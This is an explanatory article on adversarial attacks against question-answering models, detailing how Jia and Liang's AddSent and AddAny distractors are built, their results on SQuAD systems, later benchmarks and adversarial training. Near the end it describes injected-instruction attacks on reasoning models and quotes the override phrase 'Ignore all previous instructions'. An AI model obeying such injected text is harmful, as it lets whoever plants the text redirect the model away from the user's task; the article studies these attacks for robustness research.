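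Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance by scoring one worker's answer against the others. People scored 86.8 on the test questions and 90.5 on the development questions. They lost points mostly by highlighting slightly more or less text, such as "monsoon trough" instead of "movement of the monsoon trough". The human score also depends on the method, since *NewsQA* (2016) reports 80.7 on the same dataset. A gap of a few points between a system and people therefore means little.

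Some researchers suspected that systems were reaching high scores by a shortcut. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, described one, which is to look for text of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question, and choose the candidate with the most question words nearby. In one SQuAD example, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. One sentence in the passage describes building at many palaces and churches, and the next lists three of them with dates in brackets. A reader has to connect the two sentences to know what the dates mean, but a system using the shortcut gets the correct answer, 1688–1692, by taking the date beside the church's name.

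Weissenborn and colleagues built a simple system called FastQA to test how far this shortcut could go. A basic version scored 58.2 on the development questions, and marking which words in the passage also occur in the question raised the score to 71.8. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test questions, compared with 77.9 for the best single system on the public ranking at the time. When they examined some of FastQA's answers by hand, they found that the shortcut could account for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors.

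In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues later measured how often SQuAD allows such shortcuts. For 76.3% of the development questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF, a widely used system from 2016, scored 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the rest. It still scored 44.6 with only the first four words of each question.

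These figures show that a shortcut would work on most of SQuAD, but a system that understood the passages would also answer those questions correctly. To tell the two apart, a test needs passages where the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

### AddSent: turning a question into a distractor

AddSent, Jia and Liang's main attack, creates adversarial passages in four steps. Their example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

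1. **Alter the question.** The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet. It replaces each name or number with the word that has the nearest embedding and the same part of speech. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", giving "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If no word changes, the program gives up and leaves the passage alone.
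2. **Choose a fake answer of the same type.** The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types, each with a fixed fake answer that Jia and Liang chose by hand. For a person, it is "Jeff Dean". In the ABC example, the software recognises the correct answer as a proper noun but not as the name of a person, place or organisation, so the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. **Combine them into a statement.** About 50 grammatical rules turn questions into statements. One rule changes "What [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]." The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
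4. **Repair and filter the statement.** Five crowd workers each correct the sentence independently. Three others then reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer, which leaves up to five approved sentences.

The ABC sentence is already grammatical after the third step, but others need correcting. For the question about where Tesla moved in 1880, the program produced "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881." A crowd worker changed this to "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

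The original answer remains correct because the added sentence answers a different question. It is about NBC and foreign distribution, so it does not contradict what the passage says about ABC and domestic distribution. In *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia (2020) compares the method to minimal pairs, which linguists use to study how a small difference in form changes a sentence's meaning. The added sentence differs as little as possible from one that would answer the question.

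This works only if the first step changes the meaning. If the program replaced a word with a near-synonym, the passage might contain two answers, and the crowd workers' filter exists partly to catch such cases. Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the end of the passage, though they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. In the middle, it could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and at the beginning, it would be where readers expect the topic of the paragraph.

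The distractor also fits both parts of the shortcut that Weissenborn and colleagues described. "Central Park" is a proper noun, like the correct answer, and the words "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" surround it. To reject it, a system has to notice that "NBC" is not "ABC" and "foreign" is not "domestic".

### Four attacks with different access to the model

Jia and Liang built four versions of the attack, which need different amounts of information from the system under test.

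| Attack | Text added to the passage | Information needed from the model |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent | The approved sentence that causes the worst answer | Its answer with each approved sentence |
| AddOneSent | An approved sentence chosen at random | None |
| AddAny | Ten words, drawn from common words and the question | Probabilities of possible answers, over thousands of queries |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | The same as AddAny |

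AddSent and AddOneSent use the same approved distractor sentences. Some questions have none, so both attacks leave the passage unchanged for those questions, and the system's ordinary score goes into the average. The averages therefore understate the damage on questions that have a distractor.

AddAny does not try to write a sentence. It starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent words in English texts, and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random words from the list and every word of the question, and keeps the one that gives the lowest expected F1:

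$$E = \sum_{a} P(a \mid p+s,\; q)\; F_1(a, a^*)$$

Here *p* is the passage, *s* the added words, *q* the question and *a*\* the correct answer. The sum covers every possible answer *a*, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it.

The search needs these probabilities because the model's final answer often stays the same while its confidence changes. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and the other possible answers share no words with it. If a new word lowers this probability to 0.6, the model still answers correctly and its F1 remains 100. But the expected F1 falls from 90 to 60, so the search can detect that the new word helped the attack.

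The search stops as soon as the model's answer shares no words with the correct one. If it has not stopped after three rounds, the program adds four new random sequences and continues with all five for three more rounds. For a question of 12 words, about the average length, one round on one sequence takes up to 320 queries. A full search can therefore take 5,760 queries.

Jia and Liang illustrate AddAny with five words instead of ten. For the Tesla question, the search begins with "spring attention income getting reached" and ends with "tesla move move other george". The model then answers "george" instead of "Prague". AddAny doesn't check that its words leave the correct answer intact, but the results are gibberish and make no claim that could contradict the passage. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words, to test whether a model can fail when the added text does not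 repeat them.

### Results on 1,000 questions

AddAny and AddCommon are slow, so Jia and Liang used 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the development set. They developed the attacks on single and ensemble versions of two systems, Match-LSTM and BiDAF. An ensemble combines several trained networks. The table gives the F1 scores.

| System | No attack | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
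|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |

The average fell to 31.3 under AddSent and 6.7 under AddAny. Combining several networks gave no protection against AddAny, and the BiDAF ensemble scored highest without an attack but lowest under AddAny.

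Under AddCommon, the average was 46.1. Keyword matching explains this result less well, because the search adds no words specifically to match the question. Some models evidently have other weaknesses that a search with thousands of attempts can find. Scores were much lower under AddAny, which also draws on the question's own words, so those words help the attacker considerably.

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more published systems that they had not used while developing the attacks. They did not run AddAny on these systems, because some did not provide answer probabilities. The table shows five of the sixteen systems, ordered by their scores under AddSent, and the average for all sixteen.

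| System | No attack | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| SEDT, ensemble | 80.1 | 46.5 | 35.0 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Average of all sixteen | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

A random approved sentence lowered the average by 28.8 points, and the worst one lowered it by 39.0. Almost three quarters of the drop therefore required no access to the system. All sixteen systems were vulnerable, including the logistic regression model from the original SQuAD study, which is not a neural network but adds up weights for features such as how many words a sentence shares with the question.

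Scores on the original passages did not reliably predict scores under attack. SEDT's ensemble scored almost 11 points higher than Dynamic Chunk Reader on the original passages, but nearly 3 points lower under AddSent. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best under attack, about 6 points ahead of the next system. Jia and Liang suggest that this is because Mnemonic Reader compares distant parts of the passage with each other, which might help it find more evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this.

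### Transfer between models

AddSent and AddAny choose their text to fool one particular model. To see whether it would fool others, Jia and Liang tested each of the four main models on the examples they had built for the other three. These are the average F1 scores, calculated from their results:

| Attack | Examples built for the model itself | Examples built for another model |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.1 |
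| AddAny | 6.7 | 51.0 |

AddSent's examples transferred well between models. The same four models averaged 43.4 under AddOneSent, so the worst sentence for one model was also worse than a random choice for the others. This suggests the models have similar weaknesses.

AddAny's words were much more specific to the model they targeted. They still lowered the other models' scores by about 25 points on average, but most of the extra damage disappeared. Transfer was strongest from the BiDAF ensemble to the single BiDAF model, which fell to 25.0. In the opposite direction, the ensemble scored 46.4. An attacker who cannot query the target would therefore do better with AddSent's grammatical sentences than with AddAny's gibberish, although AddAny is much stronger when it has full query access.

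### Whether the sentences also mislead people

Jia and Liang also tested crowd workers on the original and altered passages, because the models' errors would be weak evidence of how well they understand language if the distractors confused people too. Three workers answered each question by copying text from the passage, and the majority answer counted. People scored 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

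Much of the 13.1-point drop in human performance under AddSent comes from the way the attack works. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of a passage. People make occasional mistakes even without a distractor, so each extra version gives them another chance to get an answer wrong.

If answers were either completely right or completely wrong, people were right 92.6% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, five groups would all answer the same question correctly 68.1% of the time (0.926⁵). Taking the worst of five would then lower the human score by more than 24 points even if all five passages were identical to the original. The real effect is smaller because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult questions and many questions have fewer than five approved sentences.

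The models do not have this problem, because a trained system normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same passage and question. Repeating the original five times would not lower its score, so if adding one of five distractors changes the answer, the distractor caused the change.

AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison because each question has only one version. People lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems lost an average of 28.8. People's mistakes also differed from the systems'. When people answered a question correctly on the original passage but wrongly under AddSent, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang conclude that many of the others were ordinary mistakes.

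They also checked by hand 100 cases in which AddSent had made the BiDAF ensemble fail. The added sentence could be read as an answer to the question in only one case, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven other sentences had small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", but all were easy to understand. With one invalid case in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, which is still far too low to explain the models' losses. They also checked 100 AddAny failures in a similar way and found no added text that contradicted the correct answer.

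Sugawara and colleagues independently examined 60 questions from AddSent and 60 from ordinary SQuAD, without knowing how the baseline system had answered them. All 120 were solvable, and five in each sample were ambiguous. The samples are small, but they show no sign that the distractors made questions ambiguous.

Ten of the sampled SQuAD questions had only one candidate answer of the right type in the passage, compared with three of the sampled AddSent questions. When there is only one such candidate, a system can find the answer by its type alone. A distractor prevents this by adding a second candidate.

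### Why the models failed

Jia and Liang studied errors on questions that the four main models had answered exactly right before the attack. When AddSent made a model fail, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The models mistook the added sentence for the relevant one, rather than being generally confused by a longer passage.

In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer in the passage is John Elway, which the BiDAF ensemble originally gave. AddSent then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model's answer changed to "Jeff Dean". The added sentence has the wrong name, number and event, and it doesn't mention anyone's age.

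In 75 of 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, the distractor changed a name from the question. Another 33 used an antonym and 17 changed a number or date, with some distractors in more than one category. In seven cases, crowd workers had made other changes. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption". The model took its answer, "corruption", from this sentence, although it is about the wrong country and does not describe a method.

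A few errors occurred because BiDAF predicts the first and last words of an answer separately. The distractor can affect one and not the other, so the answer runs from the original text into the added sentence. In 5.0% of the single version's failures, the answer was longer than 29 words, the length of the longest correct answer in the development set. Match-LSTM works similarly, but a fixed rule prevents very long answers.

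#### When the models resisted

The models held up better on short questions. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question when it creates the distractor. A single change can remove most of the resemblance to a short question, while a distractor based on a long question keeps many of the original words and still looks relevant.

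The models also did better when the question repeated a phrase from the passage. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of its failures.

Success on short questions and on questions that share an exact phrase with the passage is not good evidence of understanding. A system that only compared words would also do well on both, because the distractor is less similar to a short question and an exact phrase makes the real answer easier to match. Some of the remaining correct answers may therefore come from the same word matching that caused the errors.

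#### Which words the models used

The 2018 paper *Did the Model Understand the Question?* tested this idea more directly on a later system with an F1 score of 84.6 on unaltered examples. It used attribution, which estimates how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer. The attack succeeded on 508 of 1,000 AddSent examples whose questions the model had answered correctly without the distractor.

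The attack failed on 63% of the examples in which the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed strongly to the original answer, and on 40% of the others. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the model, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. The model apparently relied on "Melfi" and ignored the difference between a count and a mayor.

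Attribution can therefore help an attacker decide which words to keep. But a sentence that keeps more of the important words is also more similar to the question overall, so the comparison of percentages does not prove that these particular words made the difference. The edited examples are better evidence that they did, although there are only a few, and some also moved the sentence to the beginning of the passage.

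#### Choosing between sentences

Sugawara and colleagues separated two ways a model could fail, by choosing the wrong sentence or by failing to find the answer within the right one. They took the questions whose answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question, and gave BiDAF either the whole passage or only that sentence.

| Dataset | F1 with the whole passage | F1 with only the most similar sentence |
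|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| AddSent | 58.2 | 81.1 |

On ordinary SQuAD, removing the rest of the passage made little difference. On AddSent, it raised the score by almost 23 points, to nearly the same level as on SQuAD. BiDAF could find the answer in the right sentence, but the other sentences distracted it. (Its scores here are higher than in Jia and Liang's experiment, probably because Sugawara and colleagues averaged over all the examples in the dataset instead of taking the worst one for each question.)

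The result also suggests that "keyword matching" is too simple a description of BiDAF. On all of these questions, counting shared words would have identified the sentence with the answer, but BiDAF often chose another sentence, perhaps because of its word order or the type of answer it contained.

Jia concludes that SQuAD requires only a very simplified form of question answering, since a system trained on it can score highly without learning to detect the small differences in meaning that AddSent tests. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) examines how models come to rely on shortcuts, using two synthetic datasets with labels that show which questions have one. Models learned to answer those questions earlier than the harder ones. When shortcut questions made up a large share of the training data, they also kept models from learning more sophisticated reasoning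 later in training.

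## Adversarial SQuAD as a benchmark since 2017

Jia and Liang published their data and code in 2017, including scripts for running AddSent on any SQuAD system. Other researchers could then test new systems on the same questions and report adversarial scores alongside ordinary ones. *QANet* (2018), for example, submitted a model with an F1 score of 84.6 on ordinary SQuAD to a server that tested it on AddSent and AddOneSent. These two test sets together became known as adversarial SQuAD.

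### The files and the scoring

Hugging Face's *squad adversarial* page lists 3,560 records for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent. Each record contains a passage, a question and the accepted answers. In one record, the question is "What day was the Super Bowl played on?", and the passage ends with a distractor that gives a date in 1991 for the "Champ Bowl".

Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions, and the record format allows both original and altered passages, so AddOneSent probably has 1,000 original records and 787 altered ones. By the same reasoning, AddSent has 2,560 altered records, or about three for each question that has a distractor.

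Since only the worst answer to each question counts, the AddSent score is:

$$\text{AddSent score} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\;\min_{v \in V_i} F_1\big(f(v),\, a_i\big)$$

Here *V*ᵢ is the set of altered versions of question *i*, *f*(*v*) is the model's answer to version *v*, and *a*ᵢ is the correct answer. If a question has no approved distractor, *V*ᵢ contains only the original. Suppose a model's F1 scores on three versions of a question are 100, 40 and 0. Its AddSent score for that question is 0. Its AddOneSent score is the one for the version Jia and Liang picked at random, which would be 47 on average. A plain average over all 3,560 records is much more lenient than AddSent's rule and also includes the unaltered passages.

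Using the same distractors for every model makes scores comparable but weakens the attack, because the worst of three sentences from 2017 is unlikely to be the most harmful sentence for a model built years later. The files are also public, so newer language models may have seen the questions and answers in their training data.

A model can also learn the distractors' pattern, since the distractors all come at the end of the passage and their fake answers come from a short list. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with similar distractors, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractors to the beginning of the passage and changed the fake answers, for instance replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage". The retrained model scored only 39.2 on this version, little better than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training.

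*Power in Numbers* (2024) describes a similar failure in ELECTRA-small, a newer but very small model. After training on passages with one distractor at the end, it scored below 35 on passages with two or more.

### Scores beside the clean score

*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) compared several systems on both test sets. The table also includes two of the 2017 systems. The last column gives the difference between the clean score and the AddSent score.

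| System | Clean F1 | AddOneSent | AddSent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single (2017 test) | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single (2017 test) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 31.9 |
| KAR | 83.5 | 72.3 | 60.1 | 23.4 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.6 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 28.1 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 30.4 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 92.4 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 28.9 |

BERT scored 14.4 points higher on AddSent than the best system of 2017, but it also scored 12.9 points higher on clean passages. The gap between its two scores was almost as large as the earlier system's, so most of its improvement on AddSent came from better reading comprehension in general rather than greater resistance to distracting sentences.

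These figures understate how much distractors lower BERT's score, because about 213 of the 1,000 questions probably have no distractor. If BERT scored 91.4 on those questions, its average on the rest would be about 66 under AddOneSent and 53 under AddSent.

KAR has the smallest gap, although its clean score is almost 8 points below BERT's. It uses WordNet, the same dictionary that AddSent uses to find antonyms. This may help it distinguish "foreign" from "domestic", but the advantage might not hold for distractors from another source.

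The adversarial training in the last row of the table uses small changes to word embeddings, not distractor sentences. It removed about 12% of BERT's remaining error on clean passages but only 6% on AddSent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the higher AddSent score came mostly from better reading comprehension in general.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, had more success making such changes earlier, while BERT was still learning from unlabelled text. A smaller version of BERT gained 2.3 points on clean data (from 88.5 to 90.8), 6.4 on AddSent and 5.0 on AddOneSent.

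Across a wider range of models, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) found that adversarial scores generally rise with clean scores. Individual models deviated more from this trend than they did on ordinary text from new sources. A clean score is therefore a reasonable but imprecise guide to the adversarial score.

### The 2026 error analysis

The most recent detailed study, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), is a university course project. It tested two versions of ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT. The versions have 14 million and 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The study reports exact match, the share of answers identical to an accepted one, so its scores cannot be compared directly with the F1 scores above.

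| Model | Clean, exact match | AddSent, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 78.16 | 53.99 |
| ELECTRA-base | 85.46 | 68.90 |
| ELECTRA-base, best version after training on AddSent | 90.73 | 89.89 |

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh classified 2,089 ELECTRA-small errors by question type, answer type, complexity, kind of mistake and linguistic pattern. The model chose a distractor in only 20.7% of the errors. Another 30.6% were partial matches, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", which would have received partial credit under F1.

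Jia and Liang's share was 96.6%, but they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack. An error analysis without that restriction also includes mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

The ELECTRA study attributes 40.4% of the errors to negation and 29.9% to confusion between names or other items of the same type. The second figure fits AddSent's design, but the first is surprising because AddSent uses antonyms and changed names and has no rule for adding "not". Negation may not have caused the errors, since many passages contain a negation unrelated to the question, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh do not report how often negation occurs in the questions the model answered correctly.

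Their figures are also inconsistent. The breakdown by complexity, which covers all 3,560 records, implies that ELECTRA-small answered 41% correctly, but the reported baseline is 54%.

The near-equal scores in the last row of the table need even more caution, because the model may have trained on questions it later answered in the test. The 1,779 AddSent examples used for training are almost exactly half of the public file, and the study does not explain how it kept training and test questions apart. Several records share the same question, so splitting the file by record would put many questions and their answers in both sets. The study also lists 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples for training, exactly the number of questions in the development set that AddSent comes from.

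Today's leading models appear to have no published AddSent scores. One of the closest tests of a large language model is in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), which uses questions that require several facts and adds whole fake paragraphs that form an alternative chain of reasoning. On 250 examples, GPT-4's F1 score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs, and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results do not show how current models would do.

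### Later reading tests

SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, removes the guarantee that every question has an answer in the passage. Crowd workers wrote 53,775 new questions that the passages do not answer, although each passage contains something of the type the question asks for. The passages stay the same, and the system has to recognise when they do not answer the question.

A leading system initially scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people. People kept their lead for about a year. By 2019, Yang and colleagues had listed a single model that scored 90.1.

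#### Multiple-choice exams

Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, adapted AddSent to RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students with four options per question. Their program makes each distractor in three steps:

1. It replaces nouns and numbers in the question with words that have similar embeddings, and may replace one verb, adjective or adverb with its antonym. If nothing changes, as happens for 28.9% of the questions, it inserts "not".
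2. It joins the altered question to one of the exam's own wrong options.
3. It inserts the result at a random place in the passage.

The program then repeats these steps with another wrong option, so each passage gets two distractors. Unlike in the original AddSent, no crowd workers correct the sentences. Si and colleagues also tried replacing the three wrong options with phrases from the passage, which they left unchanged.

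| Model | Original accuracy | With two distractor sentences | With new wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5% | 25.5% | 32.9% |
| XLNet | 79.9% | 54.1% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa | 83.7% | 62.3% | 48.8% |
| ALBERT | 86.0% | 69.2% | 52.0% |

With distractors, BERT did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The other three models did better with the added sentences but lost more accuracy from the new options. A model that resists one kind of distraction may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

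In a sample of 50 questions for each test, professional annotators chose the correct answer 89.8% of the time with the added sentences and 95.9% with the new options. They had made no mistakes on the original sample.

#### Questions written against a live model

In *Beat the AI* (2020), Max Bartolo and colleagues had people try to write questions that a model would get wrong, with the model answering as they wrote. This produced three datasets, one each for BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The writers could use any kind of difficulty they thought of, so the questions do not share a simple template like AddSent's. But each dataset depends on the weaknesses of the model it was written against.

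Ordinary changes to the passages also lowered models' scores on these datasets. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. The scores of 13 language models fell by an average of 11.0% to 12.7% on the three datasets, compared with 3.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

#### Natural edits

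Wikipedia's editors made the changes in this test for their own reasons, such as to correct a passage, add to it or, occasionally, vandalize it. Wu and colleagues kept an edited passage only if the accepted answers to at least one question still appeared in it.

The edits had little effect on the SQuAD performance of BERT and similar models. None of the 16 models lost more than 3.06% of its score, even when Wu and colleagues looked at answerable and unanswerable questions separately. An edit was more likely to cause an error if it changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of the answerable cases where every model still succeeded, but in only 34.5% of those where at least one model failed.

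Wu and colleagues then collected 234 SQuAD questions with edits that had fooled these smaller models, and tested larger models on them. The share of GPT-4o's replies that contained a correct answer fell from 93.16% to 85.9%. Because they had selected difficult questions, this drop does not show how often edits mislead GPT-4o in general. People could still find the correct answer in 86% of a related sample of 210 edited passages, so invalid examples may have caused some of the models' apparent errors.

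### Distraction in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might let them notice irrelevant text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on eleven datasets with three kinds of distractor: a random document, a random earlier conversation, and a "hard negative", which is text that a language model wrote for the particular question.

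Random documents and conversations are irrelevant, but unlike AddSent's sentences, they do not imitate the question. Hard negatives are closer to AddSent in purpose. Lee and colleagues filtered out any distractors that might help a model.

The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random conversations and 48.0 with hard negatives. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. Using ordinary averages, Gemini's score would fall from 80.2 to 57.0 with hard negatives, and the largest reported loss, 80.6% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, would be about 45%. Irrelevant text clearly still distracts these models, but the 80.6% figure overstates the effect.

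The most relevant results for reading comprehension come from two datasets, MultiHop-RAG and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several texts.

| Model | Dataset | Clean | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultiHop-RAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MultiHop-RAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
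| gpt-oss-120b | MultiHop-RAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Random documents had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but hard negatives lowered its score by about 50 points. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern on MultiHop-RAG. A document's resemblance to the question therefore matters a great deal for some models but does not explain every failure.

Lee and colleagues also claim that random text alone can undermine a model's alignment. Their main evidence is a fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias. However, their results show a score of 60.5 with hard negatives and 90.0 with random documents.

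When distractors were present, accuracy fell as the models' reasoning grew longer. Giving the models tools such as search and a calculator raised their scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that such systems rely on whatever their tools return, and that an early mistake affects later steps.

#### Inserted tasks

In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted an unrelated task, such as a competition mathematics problem or a logic puzzle, into the user's message, with an instruction that conflicted with the model's original task. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, logic puzzles reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 99.0% to 84.9%, its worst result on that test. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every type of inserted task.

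A model that follows an instruction inserted into the text has not necessarily misunderstood the text. AddSent adds an irrelevant statement that a careful reader has no reason to act on. An inserted instruction creates a conflict about whom or what to obey, because a model usually should follow instructions in a user's message.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that this conflict was the main problem for DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on MMLU-Redux also fell below 1% with ordinary prompt injections with no reasoning task, such as "Ignore all previous instructions". These results show a serious weakness in handling instructions, but they are poor evidence about reading comprehension. Like GPT-4o, the models in both distraction studies are no longer the strongest available.

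### Understanding or one artificial pattern

Jia and Liang intended AddSent to reward systems that understand language instead of matching words. In one respect it does, because rejecting a distractor requires noticing a small difference in meaning that people rarely miss. Systems' weakness to distractors is also not limited to AddSent's sentences, since Si and colleagues found it in exam questions with distractors from a different program.

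However, a system can learn to reject AddSent's distractors without understanding them. Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on exam passages with added distractors, which raised its accuracy on their version of AddSent from 62.3% to 88.0%. The retrained model scored lower on the original passages, at 82.1%, which suggested that it was using the distractors to identify the answer.

To test this, they inserted the question into the passage together with the correct answer. This should make the task easier, and the ordinary RoBERTa model answered 95.8% of the questions correctly, but the retrained model answered only 19.7% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The retrained model had apparently learned to reject any option that appeared in a sentence resembling the question.

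A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a model has trained only on ordinary passages and its answer changes to "Jeff Dean", it has failed to tell two different statements apart. A high score is good evidence that a model can tell them apart only if it could not have learned the pattern in training, which is hard to establish for a language model trained on much of the web.

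Even an untrained model's score covers only a small part of reading, because AddSent tests only whether a system notices a changed name, number or adjective in one added sentence. It does not measure how often a system will fail on ordinary text, where Wu and colleagues found that most edits to a passage did little harm. A useful check for a new model would be to run it on both the original files and a version with new fake answers and distractors in other positions, as Jia and Liang did in 2017. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that the model had learned the pattern.

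## What training on attack examples repairs

Adversarial training adds attack examples, with their correct answers, to a model's training data. It usually helps against the attack that generated the examples. But an attacker can switch to another attack, and ordinary users make mistakes that don't follow any attack program's rules. The training is much more useful if it also protects against attacks it didn't include.

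### The training loop and its cost

In its full form, which Goodfellow and colleagues used for images, adversarial training attacks the model again at every step. The program takes a batch of training texts, alters them to fool the current version of the model, and updates the parameters on both the original and the altered texts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\, J_\theta(x,\,y) + J_\theta\big(A_\theta(x),\,y\big) \Big]$$

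Here *θ* is the model's parameters, and *A*_θ(*x*) is the text the attack produces from *x* when the model has those parameters. Each update changes the model, so the next batch needs new attack examples.

Jia and Liang point out that training on attack examples is feasible only if the attack is fast. AddAny can take 5,760 queries per question, so one pass over more than 80,000 SQuAD training questions could take over 460 million runs of the model. AddSent needs crowd workers for every sentence. Jia and Liang therefore left out the crowd workers and made one uncorrected distractor for each training question in advance.

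Gradient attacks are fast enough to run throughout training if they are simplified. In their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a single gradient calculation to choose one edit for every word and made all the edits at once. With this method, training took three times as long as usual.

### Classifiers trained on HotFlip's edits

For the news classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a similar shortcut. They flipped 20% of the characters in each training text, choosing all the flips from one gradient. They compared this with two methods that need less computation, random character changes and small amounts of noise added to the character embeddings. Then they attacked each classifier with HotFlip's beam search.

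| Training | Error on clean text | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training also lowered the error on clean text, but only by about 47 items out of 7,600, which could be partly luck.

The attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time because the search at test time was stronger than the one in training. Beam search finds combinations of flips that a single gradient misses, so the training examples did not include those combinations. Using beam search in training would take much more computation, with about 50 forward and 50 backward passes per text for five flips instead of one of each.

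Training on random changes gave almost no protection against changes chosen to cause errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues left character insertions and deletions out of both the training and the test because they take much longer to generate, so the experiment does not show whether HotFlip training protects against them.

### Distractors in new places

Training on distractors lowered BiDAF's score on clean passages by only 0.7 points, but most of the protection disappeared on AddSentMod, Jia and Liang's variant of the attack that puts the distractor at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

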